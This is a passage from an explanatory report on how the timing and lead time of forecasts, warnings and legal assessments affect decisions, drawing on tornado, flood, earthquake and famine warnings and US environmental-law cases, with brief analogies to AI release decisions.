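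Verkade and Werner (2011) reached a similar general conclusion in another study of flood warnings. They found that a longer warning doesn't necessarily reduce the risk further, and that the best lead time depends on the forecast's uncertainty and the user's cost-loss ratio.

### When short-run forecasts matter more

A disaster relief agency, a farmer or a company may have to keep adjusting to changing conditions for years as new forecasts arrive. In *Valuing predictability*, Millner and Heyen (2017) ask whether people in this position gain more from better forecasts of the near future or of the distant future.

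In their model, there is a best choice θ in each period, and the agent picks a choice X before knowing exactly what θ is. The agent's loss in that period is

½(X − θ)² + ½α(X − previous X)²

The first part is the cost of being badly adapted to current conditions, and the second is the cost of changing course. α sets how expensive changes are. Because the size of the change is squared, adjustment costs are convex, meaning they rise faster than the change. One change of 2 units costs twice as much as two changes of 1 unit, so it helps to know early that a large change is coming. Millner and Heyen, in *Prediction*, compare this to a firm that can meet a small rise in demand by having its staff work longer hours, but has to hire people and buy machinery to meet a large one.

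Every period, the agent gets a new forecast of every future period. The precision of these forecasts (1 divided by the variance of the error) can differ by lead time. Millner and Heyen derive the value of a small improvement in precision at each lead time. The table uses their formulas for an agent who values each period at 95% of the one before and starts out equally uncertain about every future period. The middle column compares the variance of the agent's choices with the variance of the best choices, to show how far the agent follows changing conditions.

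| Adjustment cost α | Variance followed | Most valuable lead time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 period |
| 1 | 20% | 2 periods |
| 3 | 8% | 3 periods |
| 10 | 2.5% | 4 periods |

Even an agent that finds it very hard to change position gains most from better forecasts of the next few periods. The optimal choice is a weighted average of the agent's previous position and the expected best choices in the current and later periods. With α at 3, the previous position gets a weight of 58%, the current period 19%, the next 11% and the one after that 6%. The agent can largely ignore the distant future because it will get better forecasts, and more chances to adjust, before then.

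Good short-run forecasts also make long-run forecasts less necessary. Millner and Heyen therefore let the agent divide a fixed total amount of precision among forecasts at all lead times. For a wide range of adjustment costs, the agent should put very little of it into forecasts more than ten periods ahead.

Millner and Heyen also apply the model to forecasts of Atlantic hurricane tracks, which improved most at long range between 1970 and 2015. For moderately flexible users, with α no higher than 1, much of the gain in value still came from the smaller improvements at short range. Improvements at more than 48 hours contributed much only when α was above about 4, and even then those beyond 96 hours accounted for less than 15% of the gain.

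### The assumptions behind this result

In the first calculation, the most valuable lead time grows without limit as the agent's discount rate approaches zero. The advantage of distant forecasts stays fairly small, though. With α at 3, a given improvement in precision far ahead is never worth more than about one and a half times the same improvement one period ahead. Millner and Heyen also expect precision to cost more at longer lead times.

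In the model, conditions in different periods are independent, so a forecast for one period gives no information about the next. This lets Millner and Heyen value each lead time separately, but many real conditions persist or build up from one period to the next. Millner and Heyen also assume that the agent's choices don't affect the environment, so they think the model suits a town adapting to climate change better than the world deciding how much to emit.

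The model's symmetric losses are a more serious limitation for risk assessment. An error of a given size causes the same loss in either direction and in any conditions, so the model cannot represent disasters that warrant more effort to foresee. Its adjustment costs are also smooth, which makes a late change expensive but always possible, although in reality a city cannot be evacuated in an hour however much is spent.

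### A choice that nobody can adjust

The result fails if the agent can't change X after the first period, even if the losses from a poor match are the same as in Millner and Heyen's model. Forecasts that arrive later then have no value to the agent, however precise they are. The best choice becomes an average of the expected best choices in all future periods, with weights that fall only because of discounting. Conditions ten periods ahead get 60% as much weight as current conditions, compared with about 0.2% for the flexible agent with α at 3.

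Short-run forecasts regain some of their value when the agent can postpone the choice, because the agent can use any forecast that arrives before the commitment point. How much this helps depends on how soon the consequences follow. An event organiser who waits until Friday will have a one-day forecast for Saturday. Jewson and colleagues also mention a local government deciding whether to build a coastal flood defence that should last until 2100. If it waits from 2020 to 2035, it will have better sea level projections, but it must still look 65 years ahead, and the coast will have gone 15 years without the defence.

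An AI release that nobody can reverse could resemble either case, depending on whether the harm would appear within days or years. If the harm would take years to appear, a short delay may do little to improve the forecast unless tests can reveal the danger beforehand.

Sometimes a decision-maker can make the choice easier to adjust. Jewson and colleagues note that the local government might build a defence now that it can raise later, although this would probably cost more. The government could then rely more on later forecasts, as in Millner and Heyen's model.

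## How early-warning services measure lead time and what it buys

The forecasts in the last section reached the decision-maker immediately. Real warnings go through several handovers first, and each one uses up lead time. This happened during the flash flood that killed at least 135 people in central Texas on 4 July 2025.

### From a river gauge to a front door

A warning chain runs from detection through analysis, issue and delivery to a decision and then an action. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service's Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026) describes this chain for the county where most of the victims died. Gauges measure the river's level, and radar shows where rain is falling. Forecasters at the National Weather Service's Austin/San Antonio office combine these data with weather models and guidance from a regional river centre,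 which normally operates 16 hours a day but moves to 24 when the flood threat is high.

The forecasters then decide whether to issue an alert and which kind. A flood watch means that conditions favour flooding, while a flash flood warning means that flooding is under way, imminent or highly likely. The lowest grade of flash flood warning isn't sent to mobile phones, so the Austin/San Antonio office had decided to give all its flash flood warnings a higher grade. Even then, an alert may not reach a phone if its owner has opted out, has no signal or has put it in airplane mode.

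The last two steps are up to the people who receive the warning. Scripps News' *NWS gave uneven warnings, faced communication gaps in deadly Texas flood* reports that between 3:38 and 4:42 a.m., forecasters tried repeatedly, without success, to phone the county's emergency coordinator and the sheriff's office to learn what was happening on the ground. At 4:03 a.m., about an hour after the river had reached flood stage at the town of Hunt, they raised the alert to its highest level without confirmation from local officials.

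Services usually count lead time from the moment they issue a warning, which can be called the nominal lead time. What matters to the person at risk is the usable lead time:

usable lead time = nominal lead time − time for delivery, understanding and decision

A warning is in time if its lead time is longer than the protective action takes. In *The Theoretical and Observational Limits of Earthquake Early Warning*, the seismologist Sarah Minson similarly treats a warning's timeliness as the time left after users have taken precautions.

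The nominal lead time in Texas was 106 minutes at Hunt but 26 minutes at Kerrville, 9.5 miles downstream. The table applies the same delays to both lead times for an imaginary household asleep near the river. All the numbers in it except the two nominal lead times are invented.

| Minutes | Hunt | Kerrville |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal lead time | 106 | 26 |
| Alert reaches the phone | −2 | −2 |
| Household wakes up and reads it | −5 | −5 |
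| Household checks with others and decides to leave | −10 | −10 |
| **Usable lead time** | **89** | **9** |
| Time needed to reach higher ground | 15 | 15 |
| Margin | 74 | −6 |

Kerrville's nominal lead time was about a quarter of Hunt's, but its usable lead time in this example is only a tenth of Hunt's, because the delays are just as long when the warning is shorter. Some of the delays are avoidable. If the household had agreed beforehand to leave at the first alert, it would save the ten minutes of checking and deciding, and would get out with four minutes to spare. Without that agreement, forecasters would need to issue the warning at least six minutes earlier for the household to get out in time.

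The table leaves out detection and analysis because lead time is measured only from when the warning goes out. Both still take time, so a service that takes ten minutes longer to interpret its radar will have a nominal lead time ten minutes shorter.

### How services score lead time

A service that wants to know whether its warnings are improving has to turn thousands of events into a few numbers. The National Weather Service uses three for tornadoes, which Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service*, set out along with the current targets:

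- the probability of detection, or the share of each tornado's time on the ground that a warning covered, averaged over all tornadoes (at least 72%)
- the average lead time (at least 13 minutes)
- the false alarm ratio, or the share of warnings that no tornado followed (at most 71%)

In the 12 years they examined, the service met its target for false alarms nine times but consistently missed the other two.

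The average lead time is harder to interpret than it looks, because a tornado that nobody warned of counts as zero. Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, show what this does to the measure that the service used until 2007:

average lead time = share of tornadoes warned in advance × average lead time of those tornadoes

Suppose one service warns of every tornado 8 minutes ahead, while another warns of half of them 16 minutes ahead and misses the rest. Both have an average lead time of 8 minutes if misses count as zero. The first service is twice as useful if people need 5 minutes to reach shelter, but useless if they need 10.

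Brooks and Correia applied the same definitions to warnings from 1986 to 2016. When forecasters warned of a tornado in advance, the average lead time was 18.8 minutes from 1986 to 2011, with no significant trend. The table combines this average with the share of tornadoes that had advance warnings.

| | Warned in advance | Average lead time of those | Average with the rest as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
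| 1986 | 26% | about 19 min | about 5 min |
| 2011 | 70% | about 19 min | about 13 min |
| 2012–2016 | 53% | about 16 min | about 8 min |

The figure in the last column had risen eight minutes by 2011 because forecasters were warning of far more tornadoes, though about as far ahead as before. The drop after 2011 came when forecasters shortened their standard warnings and, it seems, put more weight on avoiding false alarms. The false alarm ratio also fell, so part of the drop was probably a choice about when to warn rather than a loss of skill.

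Brotzge and Erickson (2008), in *NWS tornado warnings with zero or negative lead times*, found that slightly more than 10% of tornado warnings from 2000 to 2004 went out as the tornado touched down or in the minutes afterwards. The National Weather Service used to score these warnings as having a lead time of zero. Since October 2007 it has divided each tornado into one-minute segments and averaged the segments' lead times, so a late warning can still have a positive lead time.

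Bewley and colleagues give the example of a tornado near Dallas in December 2022. It was on the ground for 16 minutes, and the warning came 7 minutes after it touched down. Counting both ends, that makes 17 segments. The seven before the warning score zero, and the other ten score 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, which gives

45 ÷ 17 = 2.65 minutes

This method has some justification, since people further along the track did get a few minutes' notice. But the service kept describing the old measure in its public documents while reporting figures from the new one, which were about 12% higher on average. Bewley and colleagues conclude that this systematically overstated performance.

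Averaging lead times across places can similarly hide differences between them. The service's target for flash floods is 65 minutes. Hunt's lead time was 106 minutes and Kerrville's was 26, an average of 66, so together the two towns would just have met the target. The inspector general's office objected to averages of this kind for that reason, Scripps News reports, and gave the figures for each location instead.

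Even the lead time of a single tornado is partly an estimate. According to NOAA's *Severe weather warnings for tornadoes*, nobody can follow most tornadoes from beginning to end, so the service uses damage surveys and radar to work out when they touched down. These scores also don't measure how people responded to the warnings. Bewley and colleagues found that the service has no data on public response to its tornado warnings and no official measure of whether they reduce deaths.

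### Why certainty leaves so little time before an earthquake

Better sensors and faster computers can shorten the early steps of a warning chain, but they can't remove a basic limit on earthquake warnings. Earthquake early warning detects an earthquake that has already begun, rather than predicting one, and sends an alert that travels faster than the seismic waves. Minson, Meier and colleagues (2018) asked in *The limits of earthquake early warning* how much time an ideal system could give if it had the earthquake's location and current size instantly and without error.

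Warning time is limited because a large earthquake takes time to grow. A fault starts to slip at one point and the rupture spreads, and small and large earthquakes look alike at the start. Minson and colleagues assume that a system can recognise an earthquake's eventual size no earlier than halfway through. Strong shaking at a distance requires a large earthquake, so a system that waits for evidence of it must wait while the rupture grows and the waves are already travelling.

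Their thresholds are percentages of *g*, the acceleration due to gravity. Shaking of 2% is light and 20% is very strong. A user 100 km away who wants alerts for shaking above 2% gets one once the earthquake reaches a magnitude of about 6.7, which the system can recognise after about 4 seconds. The damaging waves travel at 3.5 km a second and take nearly 29 seconds to arrive, so the user gets about 25 seconds of warning. A user 65 km away who only wants alerts for shaking above 10% has to wait about 18 seconds, until the system can identify a developing magnitude 8 earthquake. The waves arrive in just under 19 seconds, so this user gets almost no warning.

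Minson and colleagues also worked through a case that favours early warning, in which a magnitude 8 rupture starts off the coast of northern California and runs south towards San Francisco. The table shows the warning time in their ideal system and the time left after the delays in one of their examples, which are 2 seconds for the system to detect the waves and send the alert and 3 seconds for the user to act.

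| Alert threshold | Ideal warning time | Usable lead time | Left after a 3-second action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (light shaking) | 48 s | 46 s | 43 s |
| 5% | 33 s | 31 s | 28 s |
| 10% | 19 s | 17 s | 14 s |
| 20% (very strong shaking) | 8 s | 6 s | 3 s |

These times run until the shaking reaches the threshold in the same row. Someone who fears very strong shaking but is willing to act on the 2% alert gets even more warning. That alert could go out about 20 seconds into the rupture, and the 20% shaking arrives at about 75 seconds, so they would have about 55 seconds instead of 8.

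Alerting this early also produces many unnecessary alerts. Twenty seconds into this scenario, the most likely outcome is that the rupture soon stops and people in San Francisco barely feel it. Minson and colleagues therefore think early warning suits people who can act quickly and don't mind acting for nothing, such as train operators, who can slow their trains and speed up again if the shaking never comes. It suits users with expensive responses much less well. A follow-up by Minson, Baltay Sundstrom and colleagues (2019), *The limits of earthquake early warning accuracy and best alerting strategy*, found that sending alerts when the expected shaking is well below the damaging level produces many false alerts but misses the fewest damaging earthquakes, and performs best overall.

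The trade-off between lead time and certainty is harsher for earthquakes than for hurricanes. A city can shorten its evacuation and wait for a better hurricane forecast, but a person under a shelf of heavy boxes can do little to get clear faster, and the information that would show whether they need to move arrives at almost the same moment as the shaking.

### Do longer lead times reduce harm?

It seems obvious that earlier warnings should save more people, but two large American datasets give different answers about how far this goes.

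Simmons and Sutter (2008), in *Tornado Warnings, Lead Times, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes in the contiguous United States from 1986 to 2002. Warnings reduced injuries, by more than 40% at some lead times. Deaths fell as lead time increased to about 15 minutes, but with longer lead times they were higher than with no warning. Simmons and Sutter don't regard that last result as robust because it depends on five deadly tornadoes. A fair reading is that they found no reliable evidence of fewer deaths beyond 15 minutes.

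The other dataset concerns snow and ice. Anand (2023), in *The Value of Forecast Improvements*, matched the Weather Service's winter advisories to police records of road crashes in 11 states. Bad storms tend to get earlier advisories and cause more crashes, so a simple comparison would be misleading. Anand compared days in the same county, month and year, and adjusted for both the forecast snow and the actual weather.

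| | Tornado warnings | Winter advisories |
|---|---|---|
| Data | US tornadoes, 1986–2002 | 1.9 million county-days, 2008–2018, of which 92,537 had an advisory |
| Range of lead times | Minutes | From zero to more than two days |
| Harm measured | Deaths and injuries | Crashes reported to the police |
| Effect of a longer lead time | Fewer deaths up to about 15 minutes, no reliable gain after that | Roughly 0.5% fewer crashes for each extra hour |

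Earlier advisories had larger errors in their snow forecasts but still prevented more crashes. Anand estimates that an advisory with a fairly short lead time (the 25th percentile) reduced crashes by about 8%, and one with a fairly long lead time (the 75th) by about 16%. Snow forecast errors over a comparable range changed crashes by at most 5%. Anand (2025) reports in the published version, *Does Getting Forecasts Earlier Matter?*, that the gain from an additional hour does not decrease as lead time grows.

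Anand also used phone location data to show that, for each extra hour of warning, people made about 0.2% fewer visits to shops, offices and other places on the day of the advisory. In Iowa, snowplough crews spread about 2% more salt and other de-icing material the day before. Some driving moved to the previous day. When the advisory came more than about 30 hours ahead, crashes on that day went up, perhaps because people did their shopping early. On balance, Anand estimates that the lead times forecasters achieved prevented about 10 crashes per 100,000 people a year, worth about $150 million across the 11 states.

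The estimate could still be off because lead times weren't assigned at random, and storms that forecasters see coming early may differ from others in ways that the weather data don't capture. The fall in visits also seems too small to explain the fall in crashes. Anand calculates that it could do so only if each avoided visit prevented nearly ten times as many crashes on an advisory day as on an ordinary day. The snowploughs and more careful driving may explain the rest, but Anand didn't measure how much each contributed.

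The two findings are compatible because the two hazards differ in how many useful actions people can take and how long those actions take. The main protective action in a tornado is to get into a shelter or an inner room, which takes a few minutes. Once everyone who will take shelter has done so, more warning time doesn't help unless it allows a better action. Before a snowstorm, additional hours of warning can keep helping because people have more useful things to do, some of which take a day. A household can put off a trip if it hears the night before, a school can close, and a road crew can salt the roads before the snow falls.

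The studies also cover very different stretches of time. At Anand's rate, an extra 15 minutes would prevent about one crash in 800, so the benefit could continue undiminished over two days even if the sixteenth minute added almost nothing. Tornado deaths are also rare enough for five storms to change the result, whereas Anand had data from tens of thousands of advisory days. A real benefit beyond 15 minutes could therefore have gone undetected in the tornado data.

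Extra time before a tornado may also lead some people to do something more dangerous than sheltering. In Live Science's *Early Tornado Warnings Not Always Helpful*, Simmons worries about this and notes that 8 of 23 people killed in a recent outbreak were in cars, but didn't know whether they were trying to outrun the storm. Another possible explanation is that the most violent tornadoes get the longest warnings. Brooks and Correia's findings give some reason to doubt this, since the average lead time hardly varied with the damage rating between 1986 and 2011, at least for the four lowest of the six ratings.

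### False alarms and lost trust

Acting early is often worthwhile, but if a service lowers its threshold and warns more often, people who have taken shelter for nothing several times may stop taking shelter. Under the cost-loss model from the last section, a lower threshold is worthwhile whenever protection is cheap compared with the loss, but the model assumes that everyone obeys the warning.

According to *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, tornadoes kill and injure more people in areas where a larger share of past warnings were false, other things being equal. An increase of one standard deviation in the false alarm ratio raises expected deaths by 12% to 29%. The effect is about as large as that of lead time, which suggests that the Weather Service couldn't reduce casualties by detecting more tornadoes if that also meant more false alarms.

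Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, built this reaction into the cost-loss model. Let *c* be the cost-loss ratio and *w* the forecast probability at which the service issues a warning. A share *q* of people act on each warning. If *q* is fixed, the best threshold is still *w* = *c*, however low *q* is. In Roulston and Smith's version, *q* depends on the service's record. The lower the threshold, the more false alarms people have experienced and the fewer of them respond. The simplest assumption is

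*q* = *w*

so that a service which warns at 10% gets 10% compliance, and one which warns only when it is certain gets full compliance. If all forecast probabilities are equally common, the average cost as a share of the loss is

½ + *qc*(1 − *w*) − ½*q*(1 − *w*²)

The first term is the cost if nobody ever acts, the second is what people spend on protection, and the third is the loss they avoid. The table uses this formula for protection that costs 10 and prevents a loss of 100.

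| Policy | Share who respond | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never warn | – | 50 |
| Warn at 10%, everyone complies | 100% | 9.5 |
| Warn at 10%, trust depends on the record | 10% | 46 |
| Warn at 59%, trust depends on the record | 59% | 33 |

If everyone complied with warnings, the service should warn when the probability of the event reaches 10%. When people's trust depends on the service's record, warning at 10% is hardly better than never warning, and the best threshold is about 59%. As the cost of protection approaches zero, the best threshold approaches 1/√3, or about 58%. Roulston and Smith note that Britain's severe weather service used a threshold of 60% for its early warnings, which looks far too high under the standard model.

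The gain from raising the threshold often shrinks when Roulston and Smith allow for how uncommon high forecast probabilities are for rare events. It is below 5% for rare events and users who are very intolerant of false alarms, because these users respond only to near-certain forecasts, which hardly ever occur. The gain is largest for fairly common events and users who are only moderately intolerant. Roulston and Smith also assume a link between false alarms and compliance, which they describe as poorly understood. In reality, people may watch what their neighbours do or remember only the last few warnings.

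The model also leaves out lead time. A service that waits for a probability of 59% will usually warn later than one that acts at 10%, and with earthquakes the delay would use up most of the warning time. Raising the threshold therefore protects trust but shortens the lead time. Where there is no time to spare, it may be better to make false alarms less disruptive, as the train operators do, or to use graded alerts so that an early, uncertain warning calls for a smaller response. The Austin/San Antonio office did the opposite when it sent every flash flood warning to phones at a high grade. This made people more likely to receive the warnings, but it may also have made them less patient with them.

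### Eleven months of warning in Somalia

Even an early, accurate and widely read warning may not lead to action in time. In the second half of 2010, forecasters expected La Niña, a cooling of the Pacific that tends to bring drought to East Africa. The Famine Early Warning Systems Network, which the US government funds, and a food security unit run by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization began warning of a worsening crisis in Somalia in about August. The rains at the end of the year failed. In March 2011 the network warned that famine was possible if the next rains also failed, and they did. The UN declared a famine in two regions of southern Somalia on 20 July 2011, about eleven months after the first warnings.

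Most of the large-scale funding arrived after that declaration. The epidemiologists Francesco Checchi and Courtland Robinson later estimated that the crisis caused about 258,000 deaths between October 2010 and April 2012, more than half of them among children under five.

The lead time was long enough for much protective action, even allowing months to buy and ship food. Donors' hesitation was not the only cause of the delay. The armed group al-Shabaab controlled much of the south and had forced out many aid agencies, and American counter-terrorism law made others afraid of prosecution if al-Shabaab obtained their supplies. Aid funded in early 2011 would not have reached everyone. But these obstacles were well known when the warnings came out, so they were also a reason to start negotiating access sooner.

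Waiting for a declaration of famine was particularly harmful because, under the international classification, an area is in famine only when, among other conditions, at least two people in every 10,000 are dying each day. In a population of a million, that is 200 deaths a day. A donor who waits for the declaration, like an earthquake system set to the 20% threshold, will respond to very few false alarms but have almost no time left to act.

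### Agreeing the trigger and the money in advance

Forecast-based financing is meant to remove the slowest step in this chain by having the decision made before the forecast arrives. In an early action plan, an aid agency and its donors agree on a trigger, usually a forecast probability of a particular hazard, and on what the agency will do when a forecast passes it. They also set the money aside. *Playing the long game* (MacLeod, Kniveton and Todd, 2021) describes how to choose triggers by weighing the cost of acting, including acting in vain, against the losses it should prevent. Once the plan is in place, nobody has to argue about whether a particular forecast is good enough to act on. The sandbag calculations for the Victoria Nile in the last section were for a scheme of this type. AI developers' capability thresholds are also meant to settle in advance what result will lead to action.

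MacLeod and colleagues' test of whether a plan is worthwhile is the same as the cost-loss rule, applied to the plan's whole record, if action prevents the whole loss and acting in vain costs nothing extra. If acting costs $200 and prevents a loss of $1,000, an agency could act in vain three times out of four and still save money.

It may take a long time for anyone to see this, however. Suppose a drought comes on average once in five years, the forecast catches 60% of droughts, and 40% of the agency's actions are in vain. Over a century, the agency could expect the following:

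| | Number | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Droughts it acts on | 12 | $2,400 |
| Droughts it misses | 8 | $8,000 |
| Actions in vain | 8 | $1,600 |
| **Total with the forecast** | | **$12,000** |
| Total if it never acts | | $20,000 |

The forecast saves $80 a year on average. But there is a 33% chance that the first five years bring no drought, and about a 13% chance that they bring no drought and at least one false alarm. In either case, the agency's donors would have paid for a scheme that had saved nothing, and they might well cancel it.

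MacLeod and colleagues simulated a million sequences of hazards and forecasts for each level of forecast skill to see how long a plan takes to show a lasting benefit. They conclude that with seasonal forecasts, which give only one trial a year, more than a decade may pass before users can be somewhat certain of a benefit. Tropical cyclone forecasts should show a benefit much sooner, since a single season can provide many trials. An agency that judges its trigger by the first few outcomes is likely to abandon a good one after a run of bad luck.

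These are calculations of what a plan should achieve. The researchers also found that humanitarian organisations had rarely put the full method into practice, partly because they lacked good estimates of costs and losses. Evidence from real schemes is more limited, though some of it is encouraging. In July 2020 the World Food Programme sent about $53 each to more than 20,000 households along the Jamuna river in Bangladesh when forecasts of a severe flood passed a trigger level. Ashley Pople and colleagues compared these households with similar ones that did not receive the money for administrative reasons. The households that received it were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood, and were still eating better three months later.

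That is good evidence that the money helped, but weaker evidence that sending it early did. Isolating the effect of timing would require comparing the early payments with the same amount of cash sent after the flood. The Bangladesh scheme also had a working mobile payment system and a government that let the agency operate. The agency could not have relied on either in southern Somalia in 2011. A trigger agreed in advance can shorten the decision, but the agency still needs a way to get help to people before the flood or hunger reaches them.

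## How environmental law sets the latest moment for an assessment

An early action plan commits an agency to act once a forecast passes the trigger. Environmental law often requires a government to assess a project's effects before committing to it. American courts have spent more than fifty years deciding how late that assessment can be, mostly under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which took effect on 1 January 1970.

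NEPA requires federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement for any major action that would significantly affect the environment. If an agency doesn't know whether the effects will be significant, it first writes a shorter environmental assessment, which leads either to a full statement or to a finding of no significant impact. Under the Act, an agency can go ahead with a road or a dam even if the statement predicts serious damage, as long as it has considered that damage. A statement can therefore protect the environment mainly by informing the agency's choice, which is why its timing has caused so much litigation.

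### The timing rule and what remains of it

The Act contains little about timing. Its current text, as reproduced by the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, requires the statement to "accompany the proposal through the existing agency review processes". In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House advisory body, issued regulations that more explicitly required agencies to prepare the statement early enough to make a practical contribution to the decision, so that the statement "will not be used to rationalize or justify decisions already made". For an agency's own projects, the statement was due at the feasibility stage, when the agency was still choosing whether to go ahead. The Ninth Circuit relied partly on these regulations in *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000), a case about whaling.

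Those regulations no longer exist. The Council on Environmental Quality had issued them under a 1977 executive order, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. The Council then concluded that it might have no power to bind other agencies without the order. Its interim rule, *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025), removed the regulations effective 11 April 2025. A final rule of the same name (2026) adopted the interim rule unchanged on 8 January 2026, after about 108,000 public comments, most of them form letters.

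Agencies still have to follow the Act, which requires the statement to accompany the proposal. Many rewrote their own procedures in mid-2025 and now work mainly from those, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Earlier court decisions are still precedents, but those that interpreted the regulations probably now carry less weight than those that interpreted the Act.

The Supreme Court has also told judges to defer more to agencies. In May 2025, it ruled 8–0 that a lower court had not deferred enough to the federal railway regulator in a case about a railway in Utah's Uinta Basin, and that the regulator didn't have to assess separate projects at either end of the line (SCOTUSblog, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*). The dispute was about what the regulator's environmental impact statement left out, not when it was finished. Even so, an agency that gives a reasonable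 explanation for waiting will probably now find it easier to persuade a court.

### Too early or too late for a new reactor

The clearest judicial account of the timing problem predates the regulations and rests on the Act itself. The D.C. Circuit's *Scientists' Institute for Public Information, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1973) concerned a government programme to develop the liquid metal fast breeder reactor, which would produce more nuclear fuel than it used. The Atomic Energy Commission accepted that it had to write a statement for each large test facility or demonstration plant, but resisted writing one for the whole programme, arguing in part that this would mean looking into a crystal ball. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Scientists' Institute for Public Information v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1972) had sided with the Commission, ruling that a statement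 was due only when it built a demonstration plant.

During the hearing, the trial judge had asked when an impact statement falls due, since nobody needs one for E = mc² but somebody must write one long before there are a thousand breeder plants across the country. Judge J. Skelly Wright, writing for the appeals court, reasoned that a statement written in the first stages of research would be guesswork, and he warned agencies against modelling one on the works of Jules Verne. A statement written after the technology had proved commercially viable could be thorough and accurate, but by then the government would have spent the money and lost its alternatives.

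The court gave four questions for choosing the moment and answered each from the Commission's own documents.

| Question | The breeder programme in 1973 |
|---|---|
| How likely is the technology to succeed commercially, and how soon? | The Commission was confident of success and had a detailed schedule up to 1980, the President's target date for a demonstration plant. |
| How much meaningful information is there about its effects and about the alternatives? | The Commission had estimated one plant's yearly radioactive waste and the number of plants up to 2000, so it could work out the total. It had also begun comparing other energy sources. |
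| How far is the programme making irretrievable commitments and closing off options? | Federal spending was above $100 million a year, and the Commission admitted that this had slowed work on other new technologies. |
| How severe would the environmental effects be? | The Commission expected about 600,000 cubic feet of highly radioactive waste by 2000, which would stay hazardous for hundreds of years. |

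All four answers favoured writing the statement at once. The crystal-ball argument was especially weak because the Commission had already won funding from Congress with a cost-benefit analysis that ran past the year 2000 but left out environmental costs. The judges thought that if the Commission could forecast well enough to plan its fuel supply, it could also plan for the waste.

They didn't expect the forecast to be precise. One purpose of a statement is to show what is still unknown, and the agency can amend it as the research progresses. Snowden (2011), in *Judicial Review and Environmental Analysis Under NEPA*, likewise argues that agencies must not be free to put off a review just because the data are hard to get or the effects are uncertain.

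The third question deserves the most attention because it explains why a late statement changes less, even for a perfectly rational decision-maker. Suppose, using invented numbers, that developing a reactor costs 6 and using it brings benefits worth 10, before counting any environmental harm. At the start, the project is worth pursuing only if the harm is below 4. Once the reactor is ready, the 6 has already been spent, so using it is worthwhile as long as the harm is below 10. A statement that predicts a harm of 7 should therefore stop the programme if it arrives at the start, but not at the end. In the court's view, this shift is a reason to assess a technology while it is still under development.

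The four questions are less helpful when the answers conflict. The court didn't say how to weigh them, and didn't need to, because every answer pointed the same way. If a technology had potentially severe effects and fast-growing investment but very little data, the lack of data (the second question) would be a reason to wait, while the investment (the third) and the severity of the effects (the fourth) would be reasons to assess now. The judges left that balance mainly to the agency. But they told agencies with long research programmes to check regularly, perhaps every year, whether a statement was due, and to give their reasons if they decided it wasn't. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Application of NEPA to Long-Range Technology Development Programs* (1973) called the ruling a landmark because it extended NEPA from individual projects to the earliest phases of a programme.

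### The agreement to support Makah whaling

The Makah, a tribe in Washington state, gave up most of their land in an 1855 treaty that preserved their right to hunt whales. They stopped hunting in the 1920s, when commercial whalers had almost wiped out the gray whale. After the government took the eastern Pacific population off the endangered species list in 1994, the tribe asked for help getting a quota from the International Whaling Commission.

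In March 1996 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) signed an agreement with the Makah tribe to propose a whaling quota. It had not yet assessed the environmental effects, and promised to do so only after opponents complained in June 1997. A draft assessment came out 28 days later. On 13 October NOAA signed a second, similar agreement with the tribe. Four days later it published the final assessment, with a finding of no significant impact, and the whaling commission's annual meeting opened the next day. The commission approved a joint quota with Russia, on the assumption that the Makah would take about four whales a year. In April 1998 NOAA issued the notice that allowed the tribe to hunt.

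The Ninth Circuit held 2–1 that the assessment was too late. All three judges accepted that an agency must finish its assessment before it makes an "irreversible and irretrievable commitment of resources", but they disagreed about when NOAA had made that commitment.

| | Commitment point | Lead time of the October 1997 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | First agreement with the tribe, March 1996 | −19 months |
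| Dissent | When no further approval stood between the tribe and the whales, in effect April 1998 | nearly 6 months |

The majority saw the 1996 agreement as a firm promise. NOAA could have made it conditional on the result of the assessment but didn't, so it might have had to break its contract if the assessment had found significant effects. The assessment also presented support for the tribe as undecided, although NOAA had settled that the year before, and warned that any sign of withdrawing support would probably lead to a difficult dispute with the tribe. The majority thought all this had very likely slanted the conclusion, but they stressed that an agency is allowed to have a preferred plan before it assesses the effects.

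Judge Andrew Kleinfeld, dissenting, called the timing question close. To hunt, the tribe still needed the whaling commission's approval, which the United States had failed to win in 1996, and further regulations from NOAA, which the second agreement didn't require the agency to issue. Kleinfeld thought it wasteful to do 200 pages of expert analysis before a hunt was even possible. He also objected to inferring bias from the agency's motives. NOAA did want a particular answer, but the majority had found nothing wrong with the text of the assessment, and if courts punish agencies for having a preference on record, officials will leave their preferences out of the record.

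Kleinfeld was probably right that NOAA could still have refused permission in October 1997. The majority's best point is that NOAA had made refusing much harder, and an agency can lose an option that way too. A conditional promise would have met both concerns, because NOAA could have put off the expensive analysis until the quota looked achievable without guaranteeing the tribe a particular result.

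The court ordered NOAA to suspend the agreement and start again. It considered requiring a full impact statement because it doubted that an agency so committed could take a fresh look, but instead required a new assessment under conditions that would ensure objectivity. If that assessment was challenged in court, NOAA would have to prove it had been objective. The National Marine Fisheries Service, the branch of NOAA responsible for whales, published its *Draft Environmental Assessment on Issuing a Quota to the Makah Indian Tribe* in January 2001.

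The repeated assessment again found no significant impact. The Associated Press' *Tribe Dealt Legal Setback on Whaling* (2002) reports that a second panel of judges rejected the assessment because it had not adequately determined how the hunt would affect the local whale population or what precedent the hunt might set elsewhere. Their ruling, the Ninth Circuit's *Anderson v. Evans*, required a full impact statement and held that the tribe also had to comply with a separate law protecting marine mammals. The government published the statement in November 2023 and authorised a limited hunt in June 2024.

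Redoing the assessment did not change the agency's conclusion. The long delay came from gaps in the second assessment and from the marine mammal law. The first court ruling came too late to prevent Makah hunters from killing one gray whale in May 1999, while the appeal was pending.

### When a commitment becomes irreversible

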